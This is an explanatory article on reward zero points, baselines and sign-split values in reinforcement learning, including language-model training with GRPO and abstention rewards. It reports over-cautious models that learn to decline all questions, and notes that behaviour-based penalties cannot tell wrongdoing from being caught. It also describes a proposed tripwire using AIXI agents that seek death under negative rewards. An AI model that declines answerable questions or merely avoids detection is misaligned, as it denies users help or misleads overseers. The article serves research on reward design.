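# Whether positive and negative reward are separate signals in reinforcement learning

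## What positive and negative reward mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. After the agent takes an action, its surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. Nobody shows the agent the right action. In *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, a draft textbook chapter, Gureckis compares reward to a grade in a class. A better performance earns a higher grade, but a student can't work out from the grade alone how to answer any particular question. He contrasts this with supervised learning, in which the learner is given the correct answer, as when a child calls a bird a dog and a caregiver supplies the right word.

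Reward in reinforcement learning is nearly always a single number. High values mark outcomes the designer likes, and low or negative values mark outcomes the designer dislikes. The agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. Pain and pleasure feel like different things to a person, but the basic theory has no matching distinction, because all rewards lie on one scale. Researchers disagree about whether the theory leaves something out as a result. The answer matters to anyone who trains a robot, or who trains a language model using scores from people or programs. Part of the difficulty is that people use "negative" to mean several things, so the terms need defining first.

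### A robot at a fork

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a warehouse and has to choose between a corridor and a loading yard. Its designer sets the reward at +10 for a delivery and −8 for a collision. If the robot takes the corridor, it always delivers without a collision and earns +10. If it takes the yard, it always delivers but hits a shelf on the way, so the software adds the two amounts and records +2.

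The robot's *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here it starts at 50% for each route. (When the learner is a language model, the model itself is the policy, and an action is a piece of text, anything from a fragment of a word to a whole answer.)

In longer tasks rewards arrive step by step, and the *return* is the sum of all of them from some moment onward. Gureckis uses a robot on a grid, where each move costs 1 point, a green cell pays +10 and a red cell costs 10. Reaching the green cell in six moves gives a return of +4, and dawdling there in eight gives +2. Designers often *discount* as well, which means that they multiply later rewards by powers of a factor γ between 0 and 1:

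$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of +10 that arrives at the fourth step counts as 7.29. Gureckis justifies discounting because people and animals also prefer earlier rewards, and because an endless sum of rewards can grow without limit if they aren't discounted.

A *value estimate* is a learned prediction of the return from a given state or action. The true value depends on what the agent does afterwards. In Gureckis's example, a winning lottery ticket is worth a lot, but not if its owner immediately loses it. The warehouse trip has one decision and one reward, so there is nothing to discount. As long as the robot picks its route by coin toss, the value of being at the fork is the average of 10 and 2, which is 6.

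*Policy gradient* methods change the policy directly. In the basic version, REINFORCE, the agent samples an action $a$, sees the return $R$, and adjusts the policy's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

Here α is a step size, and the gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes $a$ more probable. The lecture slides of Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on deep reinforcement learning, describe the formula as weighted imitation. The agent copies its past actions more strongly when they came with more reward, and a negative weight makes it avoid them instead.

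The robot has a single parameter θ and takes the corridor with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. When both routes are equally likely, the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen route is +0.5 for a corridor trip and −0.5 for a yard trip. A corridor trip therefore moves θ by 10 × 0.5 = +5 (times the step size), and a yard trip moves it by 2 × (−0.5) = −1. The yard trip makes the yard *more* likely, even though it is the worse route, because its reward is positive. θ still rises by an average of 2 per trip, which favors the corridor.

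A *baseline* is a reference level that the designer subtracts from the reward before the update, and the result is the *advantage*. With a baseline of 6, the corridor trip has an advantage of +4 and the yard trip has −4. Both trips now move θ by +2. The average update is the same as before, but the zigzag is gone. It disappears completely because there are only two routes and they are equally likely. With more routes, a good baseline reduces the variation but leaves some of it. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) showed that, in general, a baseline changes the variance of the update without adding bias.

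### Below zero, below average, harmful

The yard trip had a reward of +2 and an advantage of −4, and it left a shelf damaged. If someone in the warehouse says the robot "got a negative signal", that is true only of the advantage. The damage to the shelf is separate from both numbers.

An action's advantage can also change when the rewards don't. Once the robot takes the corridor nine times in ten, its average reward is 9.2, so a corridor trip has an advantage of +0.8 and a yard trip has one of −7.2. If the robot always takes the corridor, its average reward is 10, so a corridor trip has an advantage of zero and the robot learns nothing from it. The sign of an advantage therefore shows whether an action's reward is above or below the policy's current average.

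The mismatch is reversed in Gureckis's grid, where every move has a reward of −1, including those on the shortest path to the green cell. If the agent still wanders, a step along that path has a positive advantage despite its negative reward.

Harm affects training only if the designer has attached a number to it, and that number can encourage the wrong behaviour. In an example from the Stanford CS224R slides, a simulated humanoid learns to walk, and its reward is its forward velocity, which is negative when it moves backwards. Falling forwards earns positive reward, so the update encourages the humanoid to fall on its face rather than take a step. In another attempt, it takes one small step forward and then falls backwards. If the fall outweighs the step, the attempt's total reward is negative, and plain REINFORCE makes both the step and the fall less likely. *Reward Function Design* also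 notes that when a reward function depends only on visible behaviour, a penalty for a bad act looks the same as a penalty for being caught.

In psychology, "negative reinforcement" means making a behaviour more frequent by taking something unpleasant away. For example, a car's chime stops when the driver fastens the seat belt, and the driver fastens it sooner next time. Recent machine-learning papers use the same phrase for penalising a language model's wrong answers to make them *less* frequent, which a psychologist would call punishment. In the terms of the warehouse example, stopping the chime raises the reward from −1 to 0, so fastening the belt has a positive advantage even though no reward is above zero.

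### What "separate" could mean

The question of whether positive and negative reward are separate signals may be about the information in them, how to store them, or what they do to the learner. A designer can answer yes to one of these and no to another without contradiction.

Adding positive and negative rewards together loses information. The warehouse log shows +2 for the yard trip, which is 10 for the delivery minus 8 for the collision. A robot that carried a small parcel worth +2 and touched nothing would leave the same entry, so nobody can recover the collision from the total. This matters little while the designer is content with those values, because an agent that has to maximise the total can learn from it. But if she later decides that a collision should subtract 20, she can recalculate the yard trip as −10 only if the log recorded both amounts. An auditor who wants to count collisions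 would also need both amounts.

It is less clear that the *sign* of a reward carries the information. Adding +10 and +3 also hides the separate amounts, even though both are positive. Splitting rewards into gains and losses is one of several ways to preserve the breakdown. A warehouse robot, for example, might learn more from separate rewards for parcels, shelves and people.

A designer who has both the positive and negative amounts can still add them before the robot learns anything. Or she can give the robot one value estimate for expected gains and another for expected losses, which some researchers also look for in the brain. The robot then has to combine the two predictions when it picks a route at the fork. Having both amounts makes separate estimates possible, but they won't necessarily help the robot learn better.

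The warehouse example is misleading about the updates because it has only two routes, so pushing the robot away from the yard is the same as pushing it towards the corridor. With the baseline, both trips therefore moved θ by the same +2.

Now suppose the robot has four routes, each with a 25% probability and its own adjustable score, and the usual softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities. A single update with step size 1 and an advantage of +1 raises the sampled route to about 48% and cuts each of the others to about 17%. An advantage of −1 lowers the sampled route to about 11% and raises each of the others to about 30%. The reward makes only the sampled route more likely, while the penalty spreads the freed probability over three routes that the robot hasn't tried, any of which might be worse. The same problem arises on a far larger scale when a language model chooses among thousands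 of possible next words.

The probability of the sampled action also matters. Osband (2026) points out in *Delightful Policy Gradient* that standard policy gradients weight each sampled action by its advantage alone, regardless of how likely the action was, so a rare action with a negative advantage can disproportionately distort the direction of the update. For example, when the two-route robot takes the corridor 99% of the time, the gradient for a yard trip is 99 times as large as the gradient for a corridor trip.

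Rare successes and rare failures are enlarged equally, so gradient size alone doesn't separate positive from negative advantages. Osband's remedy separates them by multiplying each term by a gate between 0 and 1, which is the sigmoid of the product of the advantage and the action's surprisal (minus the logarithm of its probability). For an action with a probability of 1%, and with no further scaling, the gate is about 0.99 if the advantage is +1 and about 0.01 if it is −1, so the method keeps the surprising success and nearly discards the surprising failure. For an action with a probability of 90%, the two gates are nearly equal, at 0.53 and 0.47. The design assumes that unlikely successes and unlikely failures are not equally useful to learn from.

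### The exchange under Ngo's post

These questions came up together in an informal discussion that the AI researcher Richard Ngo started in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a page of quick takes on the Alignment Forum. He began from the standard view that if goals are reward functions, the distinction between positive and negative motivation means little, because it depends on how one normalises the numbers. In the warehouse example, adding 100 to every reward still leaves the corridor better than the yard by 8.

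But Ngo thought the distinction became sharp in the theories of predictive processing and active inference, where a goal is a model of a state of the world and the agent moves either towards that state or away from it. This made him take the difference more seriously.

Another comment in the thread explained the contrast in terms of steering someone to an exact spot with beacons that attract or repel. One attracting beacon is enough in any space. In a hallway, two repelling beacons also work, one on each side of the spot. An open field requires a ring of them, and a person who starts outside the ring will probably just walk around it. Even a ring won't contain a bird, which can fly out over the top. This argument concerns geometry rather than normalisation. As the number of possible directions grows, a thing to avoid does less to narrow down where to go, as in the example of the four-route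 robot.

In *Valence series 1 Introduction*, Steven Byrnes uses "valence" for the quality that makes a thing or an idea seem good or bad. A reply, apparently also by Byrnes, compared it to run-and-tumble motion, which EPFL describes as a pattern in certain bacteria and other microscopic agents. The organism runs in a roughly fixed direction, then stops and reorients itself at random before the next run. It keeps going when things go well and tries something else when they go badly, but the signal doesn't indicate what to try. On this account, human thought works the same way. If the idea of standing up appeals to you, you stand up, and otherwise your mind drifts to something else.

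According to the reply, this is still reinforcement learning, but the animal also keeps a rough running estimate of how well a new random plan would turn out. It continues with its current plan when that plan is doing better than the estimate, and picks a new one at random when it is doing worse. The estimate is similar to a baseline. Positive and negative reward therefore have different effects in this example, but reward itself has no fixed zero, because the threshold should move whenever the prospects of a random plan change.

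Another commenter denied that world-models were needed for any of this. One can also describe rewards as things to move towards or away from. An agent that moves towards everything, but slightly more towards X, will end up doing more of X because the probabilities of its actions must sum to one. Shifting the zero point of the rewards doesn't change the average update, but it adds noise. The commenter sketched a proof that the update's variance grows with the square of the shift.

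The warehouse robot example supports this. With 100 extra points on both routes, a corridor trip changes θ by +55 and a yard trip by −51. The average change is still +2, but each individual change is more than twenty times that size. On this view, positive and negative motivation don't differ in kind. The commenter guessed that they feel different to people because evolution gave us a partly fixed baseline, set for an environment we no longer live in, but the algebra doesn't depend on that guess.

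There was also an attempt to find a zero that nobody has to choose. In the utility theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, a statement that is certain to be true can have a desirability of zero, since it is no news. It follows that if X is good news, its negation is bad news, in proportion to the odds:

$$U(\neg X) = -\frac{P(X)}{P(\neg X)}\,U(X)$$

If a lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth a million units, losing is worth about −1, because the ticket's expected value was already about one unit. The same equation applies to the robot that takes the corridor nine times in ten. The corridor is worth +0.8 and the yard −7.2, and these values sum to zero when weighted by their probabilities. So Jeffrey's zero works like the average-reward baseline. It is a real zero, but it marks what the agent expected, and it shifts when that expectation changes.

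A harder objection to the claim that a shift in reward only adds noise was that results of this kind assume an agent that tries almost everything and gradually sorts good from bad. In a world so large that the agent sees only a tiny fraction of it, it has to generalise to the rest, and the objector argued that shifting the mean might then break learning altogether. The defender nearly conceded the point, suggesting that the noise from exploration might multiply the noise from a badly placed zero. The zero would then have to be nearly right, and the theorem would be true but not much use in practice.

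The warehouse fork shows how the two positions fit together. If the rewards keep the extra 100 points, the step size is 0.1, and the robot happens to take the yard on its first trip, that one update cuts the probability of the corridor from 50% to 0.6%. Each later yard trip earns +102 and cuts it slightly further, so the robot needs roughly 19,000 more trips before it has a 50% chance of having tried the corridor. With a baseline of 106, the average of the two inflated rewards, the same first trip would have raised the probability of the corridor to 55%.

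The defender is right about the average update at every point during training, but a warehouse would stop using the robot long before those updates helped. The objector's case is harder to formalize because it depends on how a network generalizes to routes it has never taken. One participant suggested building such an agent and observing its behavior.

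## Choosing the zero point and the spacing of rewards

Much of the disagreement under Ngo's post was about what happens when someone adds the same constant to every reward. In an endless task with discounting, the answer is a short calculation. If the designer adds $c$ at every step, the return from any moment grows by

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

whatever the agent does. With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, every value rises by 100. An action that led by 3 still leads by 3, so the best policy stays the same. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, note that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policy alone. A designer can therefore make every reward in such a task positive, or every reward negative, without changing what the agent ought to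 do.

The calculation assumes that the agent collects the constant equally often whatever it does. This is true at the warehouse fork, where each trip has exactly one reward, but not when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts.

### Episodes that end

Suppose a robot can get out of a maze on its fifth step. Leaving gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. If the robot stays inside, the episode ends after 100 steps. The designer also attaches a reward to every step, and rewards are not discounted.

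| Reward per step | Return for leaving on step 5 | Return for staying |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | −100 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| +1 | 15 | 100 |

With a reward of +1 per step, a robot that maximises its return wanders around the maze until time runs out. Any step reward $c$ above about 0.105 has the same effect, because leaving earns $10 + 5c$ and staying earns $100c$.

A large step penalty causes the opposite problem. Suppose the exit is 15 steps away, and a pit one step away has a reward of −10 and also ends the episode. At −1 per step, reaching the exit gives a total of −5 and jumping into the pit gives −11. At −2 per step, the totals are −20 for the exit and −12 for the pit, so the best policy is to jump into the pit.

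The designer can restore the invariance by adding the constant for the remaining steps after an episode ends. If a robot that leaves on step 5 still receives $c$ for the other 95 steps, leaving gives a total of $10 + 100c$, and the constant cancels when leaving is compared with staying. Most reinforcement-learning code instead sets the value of a finished episode to zero, and whether zero is a good outcome depends on all the other rewards.

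Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found the same hidden zero in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment, though no computer can run it exactly. AIXI's model of the world assigns probabilities to what it will observe next, and these can sum to less than 1. Martin and colleagues read the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no actions. They proved that an agent maximising its value behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero. This zero doesn't have to be written into the model, because observations that never arrive add nothing to the sum of expected rewards.

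The range of the rewards therefore determines how the agent treats death. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids any action certain to kill it. Subtracting 1 from every reward puts them between −1 and 0 and makes death the best possible outcome. Martin and colleagues proved that with negative rewards the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. The usual invariance fails because the subtraction changes every reward except the implicit one for being dead. It would hold if death were an explicit state whose reward shifted with the others.

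They tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, and its designers wouldn't need to specify a forbidden act that it could work around. They also concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. Another difficulty follows from their theorems. AIXI has to learn about its environment, but it can't learn from its own death. Each dangerous step it survives makes it more confident that the environment is safe, so its estimate of the chance of dying on its current course shrinks towards zero even if the real danger is constant. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes the death reading as an interpretation of the mathematics, whereas episodes in the maze actually end.

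### Same average update, different path

So far the constant has affected which policy is best. It can also affect whether the agent finds that policy. A baseline $b$ leaves the average policy gradient update unchanged because the extra term averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\big] = b\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)} = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

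The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline may vary with the agent's state, but it can't depend on the sampled action, because then it couldn't come outside the sum.

The variance does depend on $b$. Writing $g$ for the gradient of the log-probability, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\,\lVert g\rVert^2\big] - \big\lVert \mathbb{E}[R\,g]\big\rVert^2$$

Only the first term contains $b$, and it traces a parabola whose lowest point is at

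$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\lVert g\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g\rVert^2\big]}$$

This is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to actions with larger gradients. For example, the warehouse robot might choose the corridor (+10) nine times in ten and the yard (+2) otherwise, and learn with a step size of 1.

| Baseline | Corridor trip moves θ by | Yard trip moves θ by | Average | Variance |
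|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | +11 | −91.8 | +0.72 | 951 |
| 0 | +1 | −1.8 | +0.72 | 0.71 |
| 2.8 (minimum variance) | +0.72 | +0.72 | +0.72 | 0 |
| 9.2 (average reward) | +0.08 | +6.48 | +0.72 | 3.69 |

The first row is the earlier shift of 100 points, and its variance is as high as expected. The last row is surprising because the average reward is the textbook choice of baseline, yet here it makes the updates noisier than having no baseline. If noise were all that mattered, subtracting the average would be a mistake.

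Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, explain why they usually aren't. They compared baselines that produce the same variance. Such baselines exist because variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance one give the same variance. Their first test was a bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. The three arms gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy started with about 88% of its probability on the worst arm and 0.6% on the best. They trained it with natural policy gradient, which in this setting divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, so rare actions cause very large changes.

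With the baseline 0.5 above the minimum-variance level, all 15 plotted runs reached the best arm. With the baseline 0.5 below it, some runs settled on the arm with a reward of 0.7. The gradient had the same average and variance in both cases, so neither can explain the difference.

The advantages differed in sign. When the baseline is low, nearly every arm has a positive advantage, so trying an arm makes the agent more likely to choose it again. Chung and colleagues call this "committal" behaviour. When the baseline is high, most arms have a negative advantage, and each trial makes the agent more likely to try something else next. Learning may be slower, but the agent is much less likely to get stuck on a suboptimal arm.

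In a simpler bandit, with arms that pay 1 and 0, they set the baseline at −1, which is equivalent to paying 2 for the good arm and 1 for the bad one. Out of 100 runs at each of three increasing step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 ended up on the bad arm. These runs lasted only 200 steps, but Chung and colleagues proved that with any negative baseline, there is a positive probability that the agent picks the bad arm forever. Plain policy gradient does better in theory, since its steps shrink as the policy becomes certain, and they proved that it eventually finds the good arm. It can still stay near the bad one for a very long time, as with the warehouse robot that needed about 19,000 more trips.

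They also proved that the minimum-variance baseline can be the wrong choice. In the three-arm bandit, it can fall below 0.7, the reward of the second-best arm, and then pulling that arm makes the agent more likely to pull it again. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 gives a positive advantage only to the best arm. Every update then favours the best arm, whichever arm the agent pulled, and the agent finds it with probability 1 despite the larger variance. To be sure of choosing a baseline in this range, a designer would have to know the two best rewards, which would make training unnecessary. In practice, a baseline that is too high is usually safer than one that is too low.

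The same effect appears outside bandits. Chung and colleagues trained an agent on a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. Lower baselines made the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fall sooner. With the baseline 1 below the minimum-variance level, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. With higher baselines, the agent earned more reward but never quite converged to the best route.

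*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proved that the average-reward baseline lets natural policy gradient reach the best policy, even though the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without it. The paper's explanation is that the baseline makes updates less aggressive. In the warehouse table, once the robot favours the corridor, an ordinary corridor trip moves θ by 0.08 instead of 1, so repetition alone no longer strengthens that preference. The rare yard trip now causes a big jump in θ, but in the right direction.

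### Exploration when estimates start at zero

Many agents learn values first and use them to choose actions. In Q-learning, a standard example, the agent keeps a value estimate for each action in each state. It picks the action with the highest estimate, then replaces that estimate with the reward it received plus the discounted best estimate in the next state. Q-learning has no baseline to adjust, but its estimates need starting values, which programmers usually set to zero.

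In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) studied such an agent in a world where actions have fixed effects and every action has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. In a room with three doors, for example, all three estimates start at 0. The agent goes through the first door and that door's estimate drops to −1, so when it comes back it tries the second door, and then the third. An untried action always has a higher estimate than one the agent has just tried. The agent doesn't plan or store a map, yet in a world of $n$ states it needs at most on the order of $n^3$ actions to find the goal. Koenig and Simmons proved that no method that starts without knowledge of the world has a better worst-case growth rate, even if it builds a map.

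Suppose the designer removes the penalty and instead gives a reward of +1 at the goal. The goal is just as desirable, but every estimate stays at 0 and the agent wanders until it first reaches the goal. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) summarises an earlier result that with goal rewards, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states, while with step penalties, it grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

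Whether the number of steps an agent needs to reach a goal by random moves grows exponentially depends on the layout of the states. On a plain chain of 60 states, an agent that moves left or right at random needs about 3,500 steps on average to get from one end to the other, which is tolerable. On a ladder where each wrong move drops the agent back to the bottom, it has to guess right 20 times in a row to climb 20 rungs, which takes about two million steps on average.

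Sowerby and colleagues tested the 60-state chain with a discount factor of 0.95. As they expected, the agent learned faster with the step penalty than with the goal reward. Combining the two (+1 at the goal, −1 elsewhere) worked about as well as the penalty alone.

How much an agent explores depends on how its initial value estimates compare with the true values, not on whether it is rewarded or punished. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that either penalising actions or changing the initial values makes goal-directed exploration tractable. An agent with no step penalty but initial estimates that are too high behaves much like a penalised one. Each action it tries turns out worse than estimated, so it keeps trying new ones.

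Sun and colleagues generalised this to adding any constant $c$ to every reward. The true values all move by $c/(1-\gamma)$, but a freshly initialised network still predicts values near zero, so the effect is the same as leaving the rewards alone and starting the estimates $c/(1-\gamma)$ lower. With $c = -0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimates in effect start 50 points higher, so the agent explores. With $c = +0.5$, they start 50 points lower, so actions the agent has tried look better than untried ones and it keeps choosing them. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) makes a similar connection for a broader family of reward changes, and warns that a poor choice can make the search exponential again.

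Designers sometimes want an agent to stick to familiar actions. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and can't check whether an untried action is as good as it looks. Sun and colleagues found that a positive shift improved two existing offline methods and that a negative shift made learning worse. For agents that could explore, they tested a negative shift on MountainCar, a standard control problem, and on four grid-navigation tasks, where a shift of −0.5 helped a standard deep Q-network explore.

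Sun and colleagues also tested a popular curiosity method that gives a bonus for unfamiliar situations. When they added the bonus to the Q-network as designed, the agent performed worse than with no bonus. Because the bonus is positive, it acts as a positive shift at the start, and the agent has to visit a new place before the bonus can make it more likely to return. The bonus helped once they shifted it so that it was never above zero.

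Their experiments cover a modest set of tasks, and they say that no theory yet indicates how large the constant should be. Still, the direction of the effect agrees with what Chung and colleagues found for policy gradients. Lowering all the rewards, or raising the baseline, keeps an agent exploring, while raising all the rewards makes it settle early. The constant acts through the values of untried actions in one case and, for policy gradients, through the sign of the advantage. In both cases it affects training, even though by the theorem it does not change which policy is best.

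### Spacing the rewards

Changing the distances between rewards matters more than shifting them all by the same amount. It can change which behaviour is best, and even when it doesn't, it changes how quickly the agent learns. Sowerby and colleagues sampled about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid containing a goal and a patch of lava. Roughly 5,000 of them, or 0.05%, made the intended behaviour optimal. Among those functions, the speed at which Q-learning learned the behaviour varied widely.

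The *action gap* is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. In the 60-state chain, it is about 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with the step penalty. When the gap is smaller, a learner with slightly wrong estimates can more easily choose the wrong action. Sowerby and colleagues wrote an optimisation program that enlarges the gap while reducing how far ahead the agent has to look, with all rewards kept between −1 and +1. On the lava grid, the textbook rewards are −0.04 for a step, +1 for the goal and −1 for lava. The program set them to about −0.02, +0.61 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, the agent preferred the intended action 88,364 times, compared with 83,666 with the textbook rewards. The improvement is small, and few people would have guessed these rewards, since they make the goal worth less.

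Extra rewards along the way can backfire. Placing subgoals every three states along the chain, each with a penalty of −0.7 instead of −1, made the agent learn more slowly than having no subgoals. Subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal made it learn much faster. A program that set a separate reward for every state on the chain kept all the intermediate rewards negative, so that the agent wouldn't prefer staying in those states to reaching the goal, as it might in the maze with a bonus for staying.

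### Groups of answers

Language models trained on mathematics or code often get their reward from an automatic check of the final answer. The designer has to pick a number for wrong answers, and *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives 0 and −1 as the typical choices, with +1 for right answers. The choice between 0 and −1 makes no difference in group-relative training (GRPO), even though −1 looks much harsher.

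GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the rest of its group. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. (In practice the code adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice.

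| Labels for right / wrong | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| +1 / −1 | −0.50 | 0.866 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Subtracting the mean removes any constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any scale. With only two possible rewards, labels of 0 and 1 therefore produce the same updates as labels of −1 and 1, and a wrong answer labelled 0 still becomes less likely. Some designers skip the division, in which case the ±1 labels produce updates twice as large as the 0/1 labels, as doubling the step size would. To make wrong answers count for more relative to right ones, a designer would have to weight the advantages separately after this calculation.

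If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Under plain REINFORCE, the choice of label matters, because a raw reward of −1 would lower the probability of all eight answers, while a reward of 0 would produce no update. GRPO's advantages are also zero when all eight answers are correct, whereas plain REINFORCE with a raw reward of +1 would reinforce every answer.

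Silent groups are common on very easy and very hard problems. If the model solves a problem with probability $\mu$, Plyusov and colleagues give the probability that a group of $N$ answers contains both right and wrong ones as $1 - \mu^N - (1-\mu)^N$. For a group of eight, this is about 90% at a success rate of 25%, but only about 15% at a success rate of 2%. About 85% of groups on such hard problems therefore give the model no signal, whatever reward the designer assigns to failure.

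### Paying for "I don't know"

A third outcome makes the spacing matter again. Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and $-x$ for a wrong answer. If it has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - x(1-p)$ on average, which beats declining when

$$p > \frac{x}{1+x}$$

| Penalty $x$ | Answer when confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
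| 9 | 90% |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should guess even when it has almost no idea, but if the penalty is 9, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%.

Add 9 to every reward in the last row and the model earns 10 for a right answer, 9 for declining and 0 for a wrong one. Nothing is negative any more, and the threshold is still 90%. For any three rewards, it is the distance from wrong to declining divided by the distance from wrong to right. So a designer who wants a cautious model doesn't need negative numbers. She needs declining to sit close to being right and far from being wrong. (When people rather than programs supply the scores, their zero raises questions of its own.)

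Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual spacing of rewards helps explain why models state falsehoods confidently. Some errors come from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it rarely saw. Most benchmarks then give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits its doubts. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, which is the formula above solved for the penalty.

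OpenAI's summary of that paper compares two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The other, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by 2 points. Subtracting 1 point for each wrong answer changes the scores to −51 and −4, and any penalty above about 0.04 points puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. The two models probably differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards in training. It does show that a leaderboard can hide a large difference in error rates when it scores wrong answers and refusals to guess alike.

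Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in training with *TruthRL*, a group-relative method that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one. Across four benchmarks of factual questions, they reported 28.9% fewer hallucinations and 21.1% higher truthfulness than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The truthfulness score counts right answers minus wrong ones, which uses the same spacing as the training reward, so an improvement on it is partly to be expected. The fall in hallucinations is stronger evidence, provided the model isn't just declining more questions it could have answered correctly.

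That proviso is the main worry about this kind of reward. Wei and colleagues write that in earlier work, training for accuracy increased hallucination, while training for abstention made models so cautious that they lost correct answers. Over-caution is easy to reach. With a penalty of 1, a model that is right 40% of the time averages −0.2 when it answers and 0 when it declines, so it scores better by declining everything. The change may also be permanent, because if all eight samples decline, every advantage is zero and the model gets no signal to try again, even if a little practice would have taken it past 50%.

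Group normalisation can discard the spacing that the designer chose between rewards. Suppose a group has two responses, and the model attempts the question in one and declines in the other. After standardisation, the attempt has an advantage of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1, 3 or 9. Training therefore favours attempting whenever the model's confidence is above 50%, regardless of the penalty.

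Larger groups keep some of the spacing, but how much depends on what the model samples. A penalty of 9 should produce a threshold of 90%, but in a group of eight with seven attempts and one refusal, the average update favours declining only when the model's chance of being right is below about 74%. With seven refusals and one attempt, the threshold is 50% again, for any penalty. A penalty of 1/3 should therefore encourage answers above 25% confidence, but training would push a model that already declines most of the time to keep declining at 40%. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation restores both intended thresholds, though a penalty of 9 then also produces some very large updates.

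## Keeping separate value estimates for reward and punishment

A designer who logs gains and losses separately can also let the agent learn from them separately. Most methods of this kind split the reward at each step by its sign:

$$r^+ = \max(r, 0), \qquad r^- = \min(r, 0)$$

Each reward is split into a gain and a loss that add up to the original reward. A delivery worth +10 becomes (+10, 0), and a collision worth −8 becomes (0, −8). The agent then keeps one value estimate for future gains and another for future losses.

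The formula turns the yard trip's +2 into (+2, 0), which leaves out the collision. It can capture the collision only if the delivery happens at a different step, or if the designer records both amounts before the software adds them.

The split between reward and punishment also depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale. Subtracting 1 from every reward in an endless task doesn't change the best policy, but an uneventful move that used to earn 0 now earns −1, which counts as a punishment. A learner with one value estimate should still end up choosing the same actions, while a learner with separate estimates now learns from a punishment on each of these moves and may behave differently.

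### When the split changes nothing

For a fixed policy, the two estimates add up to the ordinary one, because an average of sums is a sum of averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^+_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^-_t\Big]$$

The warehouse robot that picks its route by coin toss delivers on every trip and hits a shelf on half of them. Its expected gain is 10 and its expected loss is −4, so the total is 6, as before. In a simple table of values, if all estimates start at zero and use the same step size, the separate gain and loss estimates add up to the single estimate throughout learning.

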